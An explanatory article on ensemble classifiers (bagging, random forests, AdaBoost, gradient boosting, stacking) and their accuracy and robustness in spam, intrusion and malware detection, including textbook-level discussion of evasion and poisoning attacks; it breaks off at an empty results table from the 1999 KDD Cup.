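# Ensemble methods in machine learning and their use as defences in intrusion, spam and malware detection

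## Security classifiers and the attacks they face

Ensemble methods combine the outputs of several classifiers into one decision. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule learned from labelled examples. In computer security there are usually two categories, benign and malicious. Intrusion detection systems classify network traffic or a computer's logs, spam filters classify email, and malware detectors classify files. Engineers in all three areas use ensembles, mostly because several classifiers together tend to make fewer mistakes than one. Some researchers have also proposed ensembles as a defence, because an attacker who can fool one classifier may find it harder to fool several at once. Evidence that ensembles are more accurate on ordinary inputs does not establish that they resist deliberate manipulation.

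### How a classifier labels one message

A spam filter first converts an email, such as "Order cheap pills, free delivery", into features, which are measurable properties expressed as numbers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes a scheme that several real spam filters use. The filter keeps a fixed list of words, and each word supplies one feature, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The resulting row of ones and zeros is the message's feature vector.

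During training, the learning algorithm gives each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter scores a message by adding up the weights of the words in it, and labels the message spam if the score reaches a threshold. For example, with invented weights, a message containing "pills" (2.5), "cheap" (1.8), "free" (1.5), "order" (0.4) and "delivery" (0.3) scores 6.5, so a filter with a threshold of 5 labels it spam.

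The open-source filter SpamAssassin computes much the same sum, using rules instead of single words. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it adds the scores of all the rules that match an email and classifies the email as spam if the total is 5.0 or more. The same page calls 5.0 "quite aggressive", suitable for one person's mailbox, and recommends a higher threshold for internet providers. This caution makes sense because, as jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* points out, most people would much rather delete an unwanted advertisement than lose a legitimate email.

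### Why false alarms dominate

Two rates describe how well a security classifier works. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input can raise both rates but never lowers either. A detector that flags everything therefore has a perfect detection rate, but its false-positive rate is 100%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a rule that classifies anything with a big red nose as a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

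The proportion of alarms that are real attacks depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's detection and false-positive rates. If 100 of 10,000 network connections are malicious, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 99 of the malicious ones. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 benign connections, so half of its 198 alarms are false.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

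share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, the benign term (1 − p)F is much larger than the other term unless F is also tiny. Axelsson calculated this for a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so p is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. The table below compares Axelsson's results with the simpler example and adds what the "99% and 1%" detector would achieve at the same site.

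| Malicious share | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.002% | 99% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.002% | 100% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.002% | 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 0.002% | 100% | 0.001% | 67% |

The last two rows differ by 30 percentage points in detection rate, but the share of alarms that are real hardly changes. Between the third row and the last, the false-positive rate falls a hundredfold and that share rises from 2% to two thirds. Axelsson's inputs are assumptions, as he acknowledged, and they date from 1999, but the arithmetic holds wherever attacks are rare. He expected that staff who get mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them, and cited old lore that the best time to tamper with a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to it going off for nothing.

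### Inputs from an opponent

The statistics so far would apply equally to a medical test. In security, however, the person who produces the malicious input wants the classifier to misclassify it, and can try again after a failure.

Engineers usually test a classifier by cross-validation, repeatedly splitting one collection of data into a part for training and a part for testing. Both parts come from the same source, so the test measures performance only on data similar to the training data. Biggio and colleagues argue that an intelligent adversary breaks the assumption that future inputs will resemble the test data, because the adversary changes the inputs after the test, with the classifier in mind. They recommend that designers simulate plausible attacks before deployment, instead of waiting for real ones and retraining after each.

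In Biggio and colleagues' spam attack, the spammer can insert "good" words that are typical of legitimate mail or disguise "bad" words by misspelling them. They assume that the spammer knows every weight and can change only up to a fixed number of words. The spammer's best strategy is to go through the word list from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring the sign, until the limit is reached. Along the way, the spammer disguises each word that is present and counts towards spam, and inserts each word that is absent and counts against it. In the message about pills, writing "p1lls" removes 2.5 points, which lowers the score to 4.0 and gets the message through after a single change.

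A longer message in which thirteen spam words weigh 0.5 each also scores 6.5, but a spammer who relies on misspelling has to disguise four of them to bring the score below 5. Two filters can therefore be equally accurate on untouched mail but lose accuracy at very different rates as spammers disguise more words. To measure this, Biggio and colleagues repeat the test, allowing the attacker more changes each time, and look at how fast performance falls.

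### The vocabulary of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for this field, known as adversarial machine learning. On 9 November 2026, it released a new draft for public comment (NIST, 2026), focused on agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions as well as give answers. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It builds on an earlier series, and the March 2025 edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), sets out the terms for attacks on classifiers in detail.

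In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious input so that a trained classifier passes it as benign, for example by writing "pills" as "p1lls" in a spam message. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting classifier makes mistakes. A spammer who knows that a filter retrains on incoming mail could send spam full of ordinary business words. Retraining would then push the weights of those words towards spam, and the filter would begin to block real business mail. A backdoor attack is a narrower form of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to malicious inputs to get them past the classifier.

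Evasion and poisoning attacks both predate the current wave of AI. Vassilev and colleagues date the evasion of spam filters that used simple weighted sums to 2004, and the first poisoning attacks, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006.

The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the timing. A white-box attacker has the training data, the model's design and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a test against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit queries and read the answers. If the model returns a score, the attacker can make small changes to the input and see how the score changes, but if it returns only a label, the attacker has to trace the boundary between labels by testing inputs. Recent methods for both cases typically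 need fewer than 1,000 queries, which anyone who buys a copy of an antivirus product can make at home.

NIST calls attacks between the white-box and black-box extremes gray-box attacks. In a common version in security, the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and has data similar to its training data, but does not have the model.

An attacker without a copy of the model can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model for the same task, computing a white-box attack on it, and sending the result to the real target. Some attackers use the target's answers to train the substitute, and others never query the target. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often because different models trained for the same task tend to draw partly overlapping boundaries between the classes. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that malicious programs made to evade one model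 can evade another.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in use. The difference between transfer and adaptive attacks is easy to overlook in work on ensembles. If an experimenter computes an attack on one neural network and the ensemble catches it, the ensemble has survived a transfer attack. This is a weaker test than an adaptive attack, in which someone who knew about all the members could aim at all of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team circumvented with adaptive attacks.

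### Changing a feature vector and changing a working file

In many experiments, the experimenter edits only the feature vector, not a real file or message, and counts the attack as a success if the label flips. This is reasonable for the word-list filter, because a spammer can easily misspell a word in the actual email, which switches one feature from 1 to 0. Biggio and colleagues could therefore simulate their attack on vectors alone.

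Software is much harder, and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains precisely why. Let φ be the procedure that extracts a feature vector x = φ(z) from an object z, such as a program. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ as benign. To find it, the attacker defines a quantity that is negative when the classifier gives the desired label, and changes x in the direction that lowers this quantity fastest, within limits on which features may change and by how much. The result is a list of numbers, but a problem-space attack has to produce an actual object. The attacker therefore looks for a sequence of edits T such that the edited program T(z) still works and the classifier labels φ(T(z)) as benign.

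φ usually can't be reversed to recover a program from its feature vector, because many programs share one vector and some vectors match no program at all. φ also has no usable gradient to show which small change would help most. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey of attacks on detectors for Windows programs, concludes that attackers can hardly apply gradient methods directly to files. Network data has a similar problem. A record of a connection might list the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. If an experimenter changes only the average, no possible traffic fits the record.

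Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that a real attack has to meet:

- The attacker must have the edits available. It is often safe to add code to a program and risky to remove any.
- The object must still do its job. Deleting the routine that encrypts a victim's files makes ransomware look more innocent, and also makes it useless.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
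- The changes must survive simple clean-up that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

They found that earlier attacks often failed one of these. One method only added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the permissions the app requests, and a check for unused permissions would undo it. Real edits also have side effects. An attacker who transplants code to gain one innocent-looking feature also brings in the code's other features, which may help or hurt the attack.

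Tests on feature vectors can overstate the danger, because they count successes that nobody could turn into a working file. They may also understate it if they tightly cap how far the vector may move. Such caps are common and come from image recognition, where a large change would be visible. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the cap matters less for real objects, since an attacker can add a lot of code to a program without changing what it does. Their own method overcame the practical obstacles and produced evasive Android apps in minutes each.

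### What a fair comparison requires

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of manipulated malicious inputs that the classifier classifies as benign. This rate means little unless it is compared with the share of unmodified malicious inputs that the classifier misses. If a detector already misses 5% of unmodified malware, an attack success rate of 5% shows that the manipulation achieved nothing.

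An attack's success rate also depends on the classifier's threshold. Lowering the spam filter's threshold from 5 to 4 would catch the message with "p1lls" again, but it would also flag every legitimate email that scores between 4 and 5. The filter would flag more messages without getting better at telling spam from legitimate email. An ensemble that raises an alarm whenever any of its members does will appear harder to evade for the same reason, so comparing it with a single model is meaningful only if both have the same false-positive rate.

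An ensemble should also be compared with a single model that has had adversarial training, since it may beat an unprotected model and still lose to a protected one. In adversarial training, the best-known way to strengthen a single model, engineers generate manipulated inputs during training and add them to the data with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences against evasion that have held up, although it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on unmodified data.

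The question is therefore whether an ensemble is harder to fool than the best single model at the same false-positive rate and against an equally informed attacker.

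## How bagging, boosting and stacking combine classifiers

The usual case for ensembles starts with ordinary inputs, which nobody has altered to fool a classifier. Suppose five classifiers vote on whether an email is spam. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one member makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right whenever at least three members are right, which has probability

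10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The three terms cover three, four and five correct votes, and the factors 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which members are right. The majority is right 83.7% of the time, so it makes a little over half as many mistakes as a single member. With 11 such members the majority would be right 92% of the time, and with 25 about 98%.

A majority vote can be accurate even when each member barely beats a coin toss, provided there are many members and they err independently. Divol, in *Boosting algorithms*, applies Hoeffding's inequality to voters who are each right 55% of the time. For n independent voters, the chance that the share of correct votes falls short of its expected value by r or more is at most e^(−2nr²). A majority errs only if that share drops from 55% to 50% or lower, so r is 0.05, and for 1,000 voters the chance is below 0.7%.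 Voting reduces accuracy when members are each right less than half the time. For example, five independent members that are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 32% of the time.

The same calculation applies to false alarms alone. If five independent detectors each flag 1% of benign inputs, a majority vote flags about 0.001%. At that false-positive rate, most alarms at Axelsson's hypothetical site were real. Independent members would therefore nearly solve the problem of rare attacks, but the members of real ensembles are not independent.

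### Why members err together

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same labelled data and features, and often use the same learning algorithm. Some inputs are also hard for every method. For example, a genuine newsletter full of prices and exclamation marks looks like spam to any filter that relies on the words.

A small change to the first example shows how much shared errors reduce an ensemble's accuracy. Suppose one email in five misleads all five members, and each member is independently right on 87.5% of the rest. Each member is still right on 70% of all emails. The majority vote is right on 98.4% of the emails that don't mislead everyone, and so on 78.7% of all emails, compared with 83.7% in the first example. Adding more members of the same kind cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because the same fifth of emails would mislead them too.

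The diversity of an ensemble is the degree to which its members err on different inputs. Bagging and boosting both produce diverse members from one learning algorithm and one dataset. Stacking usually starts with members that already differ and trains another classifier to determine how much each contributes to the final prediction.

### Bagging

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", mainly with decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests, such as whether a message contains the word "pills", and each answer leads either to another test or to a label. The learning algorithm builds the tree from the top, choosing at each point the test that best separates the classes. Changing a few training examples can therefore change the first test and everything below it.

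Bagging trains many decision trees, perhaps 50, and combines their votes on each new input. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing N times at random, with replacement, from the N training examples. Some examples appear several times in a sample and others not at all.

A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. For large N this is close to 1/e, or 0.368. Each sample therefore omits about 37% of the examples, and any given poisoned example is missing from about 37% of the samples. Breiman tried samples twice as large, which omit only 14%, and found no gain in accuracy.

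Breiman's bagged trees made between 6% and 77% fewer mistakes than a single tree on eleven data sets. On simulated waveforms, where the lowest possible error rate is 14%, bagging cut the rate from 29.1% to 19.3%, removing about two thirds of the avoidable mistakes. The smallest gain was on medical records of diabetes, where the error rate fell from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that little avoidable error was left there, since the best of 22 methods in another comparison had reached only 22.3%. Most of the benefit came from the first ten trees, which brought the waveform error down to 21.8%. Using 25 trees brought it to 19.4%, and Breiman considered adding more a wasted effort.

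Breiman explains bagging's effect on classification by considering what the learning algorithm would do across many training sets. Suppose that 90% of messages with a certain feature vector are spam, and that trees trained on different samples label this vector spam 60% of the time. A single tree picked at random is right about such a message with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A majority vote of many trees almost always labels the message spam and is right 90% of the time, which is the best any classifier can do with that vector. If the trees labelled the vector spam only 40% of the time, the vote would almost always be "not spam", which is wrong for 90% of these messages.

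Bagging works only if the classifiers disagree, and some algorithms produce nearly the same classifier from every sample. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the most similar training example, so bagging can change its answer only if that example is missing from at least half of the samples. With 100 samples, that happens less than 1% of the time. Breiman bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers on six data sets, and the error rates did not change by even a tenth of a percentage point. Bagging can slightly harm a stable method like this, because each classifier learns from fewer distinct examples and the vote does not make up for the loss. A filter that adds up word weights also gains little, because averaging the scores of many such filters produces another weighted sum, which is equivalent to a single filter of the same type.

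### The variance of an average

A standard formula describes how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that each of B members gives an input a score, and that the score varies with the training data and with any randomness in the learning algorithm. Let σ² be the variance of one member's score and ρ the correlation between the scores of two members. The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by B². There are B variances of σ² each and B(B − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which gives

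variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first untouched. With σ² set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation ρ | 10 members | 100 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.307 | 0.3 |

When the correlation between ensemble members is 0.3, increasing their number from ten to a hundred reduces variance less than keeping ten and lowering the correlation to 0.05. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in the *Random Forests* chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, report that 0.05 or lower is typical for bootstrapped trees. They warn that this correlation, ρ, is easy to misread. It is the correlation that would appear between two trees if one repeatedly drew new training data and built both trees each time, which differs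 from how much the trees in one finished ensemble agree.

Averaging does not reduce bias, the part of the error that remains even after averaging over every possible training set. All bagged trees come from the same procedure, so their average has the same expected score as any one of them. Bagging therefore suits deep trees, which fit complicated patterns with little bias but vary greatly with the training data. The formula is exact for averaged scores and only approximate for votes, although in Breiman's experiments averaging the trees' probabilities gave almost the same error rates as counting their votes.

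O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, explains why some correlation between trees always remains. The paper proves a version of the formula in which the inputs stay fixed and the labels vary, and it identifies two sources of the first term. The trees reuse the same training examples, and they also tend to learn similar rules because they are all trained on the same problem. The second effect persists even if no two trees share a training example. Giving each member of a security ensemble its own data would therefore reduce the overlap in their mistakes without removing it.

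### Random forests and random subspaces

A random forest adds a second source of randomness to bagging. The algorithm still trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, but before choosing each test it draws m of the p features at random and considers only those. For classification, m is usually √p, so with 100 features it chooses each test from a new random set of ten. If the word "pills" is by far the best sign of spam, nearly every bagged tree will begin with it and the trees will resemble one another. In a random forest that considers ten of 100 features, about nine trees in ten have to begin with a different feature.

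Lowering m, the number of features considered at each split, reduces the correlation between trees but makes each tree somewhat less accurate. The exact value often matters little. Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001) and found that setting m to one or two usually gave results close to the best.

Random forests do worse when few features are informative. Hastie and colleagues simulated data in which two features determined the label and the rest were noise. With five noise features, each split had a 52% chance of having at least one informative feature to choose from. With 150, the chance fell to 15%, and the forest fell further behind boosting. With six informative features and 100 noise features, the chance was 46%, and the forest performed well.

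They also compared the methods on real email, using 1,536 messages as the test set. Bagging misclassified 5.4% of them (about 83 messages), a random forest 4.88% (about 75) and gradient boosting 4.5% (about 69). Bagging was worse than each of the others by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between the forest and boosting was not significant.

Bagging and random forests also provide an estimate of accuracy with little extra computation. Each training example is missing from the samples of about 37% of the trees, so those trees can vote on it as if it were new. The resulting "out-of-bag" error is almost identical to the cross-validation error. Like cross-validation, it does not measure how the classifier performs against an adversary.

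The random subspace method, which O'Connell credits to Ho (1998), trains each member on its own random subset of the features, while the examples can stay the same. With a list of 1,000 words, for example, the engineer might train each of 50 filters on a different random selection of 500. A random forest draws new features for each test, so a tree can still use any feature at some point, but a subspace member never uses the words outside its subset. The method therefore makes members differ even when bagging would leave them almost identical. Removing half of the features can easily change which training example is nearest to an input, and it forces a weighted-sum filter to spread its weight over other words.

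### Boosting and AdaBoost

The members of a bagging ensemble can train at the same time, since none depends on another. Boosting trains its members in sequence and focuses each new one on the examples the earlier ones got wrong.

A weak learner, in the strict sense, is a learning algorithm that reliably does slightly better than chance, however the examples are weighted. Boosting began as an answer to a theoretical question that the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s, which was whether any weak learner could be turned into an arbitrarily accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it could, and in 1995 he and Yoav Freund introduced AdaBoost, the first version to be practical on a wide scale. In his lecture slides *Boosting*, Schapire uses spam to show why this is useful. A rule such as "if 'viagra' occurs in the message, predict spam" is easy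 to find and often correct, but a single highly accurate rule is hard to find.

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe the algorithm as follows, for N training examples and T rounds:

1. Give every training example the weight 1/N.
2. Train a member on the weighted examples. Its error ε is the total weight of the examples it misclassifies.
3. Give the member the voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
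4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α). Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until there are T members.

To classify a new input, the ensemble adds the voting weight α of each member that votes "malicious", subtracts the α of each member that votes "benign", and decides by the sign of the total. A member with an error of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and has a voting weight of 0. The voting weight is 1.10 for an error of 0.1 and 2.30 for an error of 0.01. If a learning algorithm cannot use weighted training examples, the engineer can draw a new training sample in which examples with larger weights are more likely to appear.

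Suppose ten examples each have weight 1/10 and the first member misclassifies three of them. Its error is 0.3, so α = ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. Multiplying by e^0.42, which is about 1.53, raises the weight of each misclassified example from 0.1 to 0.153, and dividing by it lowers the weight of each of the others to 0.065. The new weights add up to 0.917. Dividing them by that sum gives each misclassified example a weight of 1/6 and each of the others 1/14.

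The three misclassified examples now hold half of the total weight, and the other seven hold the rest. Freund and Schapire (1997), who set out AdaBoost in full in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, note that the update always gives the last member an error of exactly one half on the new weights. A learner that does better than chance on those weights therefore can't return the same classifier again.

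Suppose the second member classifies those three examples correctly but misclassifies three examples with lower weights, and the third misclassifies three that both earlier members got right. The errors and voting weights then match those in Schapire's teaching example.

| Round | Weight of each misclassified example | Error ε | Voting weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1/14 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
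| 3 | 1/22 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

Each member misclassifies three of the ten examples, but the weighted vote classifies all ten correctly. The closest votes are on the examples that the third member misclassifies, where the first two outvote it by 1.07 to 0.92. Changing the example weights led the members to misclassify different examples, so an unweighted majority would also have got all ten right here.

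### What the theory of boosting guarantees

Freund and Schapire proved that the final vote's training error is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all rounds. If a member beats chance by γ, so that ε = ½ − γ, this product is at most e^(−2Σγ²), where the sum runs over the rounds. The bound is often loose. For the three rounds above, the product is 0.52, but the actual training error is zero.

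The bound on training error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If every member is right on 60% of the weighted examples, γ is 0.1 and the bound after T rounds is e^(−0.02T), which is less than 0.005% after 500 rounds. A single mistake in a training set of 10,000 examples would be an error of 0.01%, so the vote must classify all of them correctly.

The proof assumes that the learner beats chance on every set of weights the algorithm produces. Unlike the calculation with five voters, it does not assume that the members err independently. Beating chance gets harder as the weight concentrates on the most difficult examples, and if γ shrinks quickly towards zero, the bound stops improving.

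We can infer little about new examples from a guarantee about training examples, since a classifier that memorised its training data would satisfy it too. Early theory predicted that boosting for too many rounds would make the ensemble overfit, that is, fit quirks of the training data and do worse on new inputs. Sometimes it does, as in one of Schapire's examples, where boosting very simple rules on a small set of heart-disease records eventually raised the error on new cases. On a data set of printed letters, however, boosted decision trees made no training errors after five rounds, yet their error on new letters kept falling, from 8.4% after five rounds to 3.3% after 100 and 3.1% after 1,000.

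Schapire and his co-authors explained this by the margin, which is the share of the voting weight behind the correct label minus the share behind the wrong one. Margins of 0.01 and 0.9 both mean a correct classification, but the first is much closer to an error. On the letters, the smallest margin of any training example rose from 0.14 after five rounds to 0.52 after 100. The later members could no longer reduce the number of training errors, but they widened the narrowest margins, and the theory links wide margins to accuracy on new inputs from the same source.

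### Gradient boosting

Most boosted systems in use today rely on gradient boosting, which replaces AdaBoost's reweighting with a more general rule. The engineer chooses a loss, a measure of how bad a prediction is, and each new tree changes the scores in the direction that reduces the total loss. AdaBoost is a special case in which the loss grows exponentially as a prediction gets worse.

The usual loss for malware detection is the logistic loss. The ensemble keeps a running score F for each file and converts it into a probability of being malicious, p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). For each training file it computes the residual y − p, where y is 1 for malware and 0 for a benign file. A missed malware file with p = 0.1 has a residual of 0.9, and a benign file with the same p has one of −0.1. The next tree learns to predict these residuals, and the ensemble adds a fraction of the tree's output to the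 scores. This fraction, called the learning rate, is often 0.1 or less.

XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used open-source libraries, refine this step by also using the curvature of the loss. Each leaf of a tree, where a path of tests ends, holds a value to add to the score. XGBoost sets this value to G/(H + λ), where G is the sum of the residuals in the leaf, H is the sum of p(1 − p), and λ is a penalty that keeps these values small. If a leaf contains three malicious files and one benign file, all with p = 0.5, then G is 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and H is 4 × 0.25 = 1. With λ = 1, the leaf's value is 0.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the four files' scores by 0.05 each.

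The same quantities decide which test to use. For a test that divides a group of files into a left and a right part, XGBoost computes

gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)]

and subtracts a fixed charge for the extra leaf. Suppose a group has four malicious and four benign files, all with p = 0.5. A test that puts three malicious files and one benign file on the left has a gain of 0.5 before the charge, and a test that separates the classes perfectly has a gain of 2. LightGBM works on the same principle. It sorts each feature's values into a limited number of bins, so that it has fewer cut-off points to try, and it always splits the leaf that promises the largest gain. XGBoost by default grows all branches one level at a time.

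Each tree in such an ensemble outputs a correction to the scores that the earlier trees produced, so it isn't really a classifier, and the 300th tree would be nearly useless alone. Because the corrections are small, boosting needs more trees than a random forest. On a data set of Californian house prices, Hastie and colleagues found that a random forest stopped improving at about 200 trees, while boosting was still improving at 1,000 and had the lower error. Unlike a forest, a boosted ensemble can overfit simply because it has too many trees. They saw some sign of this on the email data at 2,500 trees, even though cross-validation had favoured that number.

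### Boosting and wrong labels

AdaBoost treats mislabelled examples the same way as difficult ones. If a harmless file has been labelled as malware, good members will keep classifying it as harmless, AdaBoost will count each of these answers as an error, and the file's weight will keep growing. In a round with an error of 0.3, the weight of each misclassified example grows by a factor of 5/3. An example that starts with 0.01% of the total weight and is misclassified in ten such rounds in a row ends up with about 1.7%. A few dozen of these examples would dominate the training of the next member.

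Freund and Schapire treat this partly as an advantage, because the examples with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous, and an engineer can then inspect them. They also acknowledge that many such examples damage the ensemble, as Thomas Dietterich had shown in experiments. Two later variants reduce the damage: Gentle AdaBoost puts less emphasis on outliers, and BrownBoost stops fitting examples that seem too hard to classify correctly. The logistic loss also helps, because its residual y − p can never exceed 1 in size, while the corresponding term for AdaBoost's exponential loss has no upper limit.

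Unlike boosting, bagging does not give extra weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. A mislabelled file appears in about 63% of the samples, usually once or twice, and has no more influence than a correctly labelled file. This difference matters more in security than in most other fields, because security data often contain accidental labelling errors and poisoning attacks can add deliberate ones.

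### Stacking

Bagging gives every member an equal vote, and AdaBoost weights each member's vote based on its own error. Neither rule was designed for members of very different kinds, such as separate models for an email's text, links and sender address. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, choosing weights for such different members in a principled way often works better than counting them equally. In stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992 as "stacked generalization", another classifier learns from data how to combine the members.

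This combining classifier takes the members' outputs as its features. It is often a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, much like the spam filter in the previous section, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text model gives an email a spam score of 0.9, the link model 0.2 and the sender model 0.6. The plain average is 0.57, which a threshold of 0.5 would label spam. If the combining classifier has learned weights of 2, 3 and 1 for the three scores and subtracts 3.2, the sum is −0.2, which converts to a probability of 0.45. The email gets through, mainly because the link model has proved the most reliable and so has the largest weight.

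The combining classifier needs training data that show how the members behave on inputs they have not seen. The standard way to get them is to use out-of-fold predictions:

1. Divide the training examples into, say, five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train every member on four of the folds and record its outputs on the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has been the fifth one. Every example now has one output from each type of member, and none of those outputs comes from a model that trained on that example.
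4. Train the combining classifier on these outputs and the correct labels.
5. Train each member once more, on all of the examples, for use on new inputs.

With three members and five folds, this takes 18 rounds of training for the members and one for the combining classifier.

The combining classifier is trained on out-of-fold predictions because the members' outputs on their own training data leak the answers. A nearest-neighbour classifier is right about practically every example it trained on, because the nearest example to each is the example itself. In Breiman's experiments with radar data, its error rate on new inputs was 36.5%, against 11.2% for a single pruned decision tree. The tree makes some mistakes even on its training data, so a combining classifier trained on leaked outputs would put nearly all its weight on the nearest-neighbour classifier, the worse of the two. Out-of-fold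 predictions would give it error rates close to the real ones.

Leaks can still occur with random folds. Malware authors release many slight variants of the same program, and if one variant is in the training folds and another in the held-out fold, a member classifier that memorises files will again look better than it is. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping each family of related programs within one fold, or by training on older files and predicting newer ones. They also need to test the finished stack on data not used in any of these steps, since the out-of-fold outputs were used to fit the combining classifier.

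### What each method reduces and what it needs

| Method | Source of differences between members | What it mainly reduces | Suitable members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Random samples of the examples | Variance | Accurate but unstable, such as deep trees |
| Random forest | Random samples, and random features at each test | Variance, by lowering the correlation as well | Deep trees |
| Random subspaces | Random subsets of the features | Variance | Any type that can manage with part of the features |
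| Boosting | Emphasis on earlier mistakes | Bias | Simple rules or small trees that beat chance on every weighting |
| Stacking | Different algorithms or kinds of data | Poor choice of weights | Good models with different strengths |

The third column lists tendencies. Boosting can also lower variance, and a stack can correct a bias that some of its members share if other members do not have it.

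Only boosting is designed for weak learners in the strict sense, although many texts use the term for the members of any ensemble. Bagging a simple rule mostly produces copies of it. If a single-word test for "pills" is right about 60% of the time, most bootstrap samples will lead to the same test, and 50 identical votes will still be right about 60% of the time. In Breiman's analysis, good average accuracy is not enough for bagging to help. The learning algorithm must reach the right answer more often than any wrong one on each input, and voting lowers accuracy on inputs where it doesn't. Stacking has no mechanism for making weak members strong either, since its combining classifier can only use the information in their outputs.

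Boosting can also combine stronger classifiers. Freund and Schapire describe a comparison on 27 data sets in which boosted rules with a single test each usually did about as well as C4.5, a standard algorithm for growing full decision trees. Boosting C4.5 itself generally improved its results significantly.

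## Accuracy on ordinary data: why security systems adopted ensembles

Security engineers began adopting ensembles in the late 1990s, mainly because ensembles did well in contests and on shared data sets. Designers also cited practical problems, such as rare types of attack, features of very different kinds and limited computing power. Some hoped that an attacker would have to fool several models at once, but the early experiments did not test this.

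### Rare attacks and the 1999 KDD Cup

An early public success for ensembles was the classifier contest at KDD'99, a data-mining conference. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) lists 24 entries, which had to sort records of network connections into five categories. These were normal traffic, probes that scan a network for weaknesses, denial-of-service attacks that overload a machine, remote-to-local attacks that give an outsider access to a machine, and user-to-root attacks that give an ordinary user full control of one.

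The organisers penalised some mistakes more heavily than others. The penalty was 1 point for mistaking a probe for normal traffic and 4 points for mistaking a remote-to-local attack for normal traffic. Bernhard Pfahringer won with an average penalty of 0.2331 points per connection, using a method he calls "bagged boosting" in *Winning the KDD99 Classification Cup* (2000).

The method was essentially a mixture of bagging and boosting, but Pfahringer changed the random sampling to focus on small classes where mistakes carried high penalties, and chose the label with the lowest expected penalty instead of the most probable label. For example, if the ensemble gives a connection a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of being a remote-to-local attack, calling it normal has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, because the penalty for missing such an attack is 4 points. Calling it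 an attack has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, because the organisers set a 2-point penalty for that false alarm. The rule therefore raises an alarm even though the connection is probably harmless.

Another contestant submitted a single model, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier. Elkan published the full counts for both entries, so their detection and false-positive rates can be calculated.

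| | Bagged boosting | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
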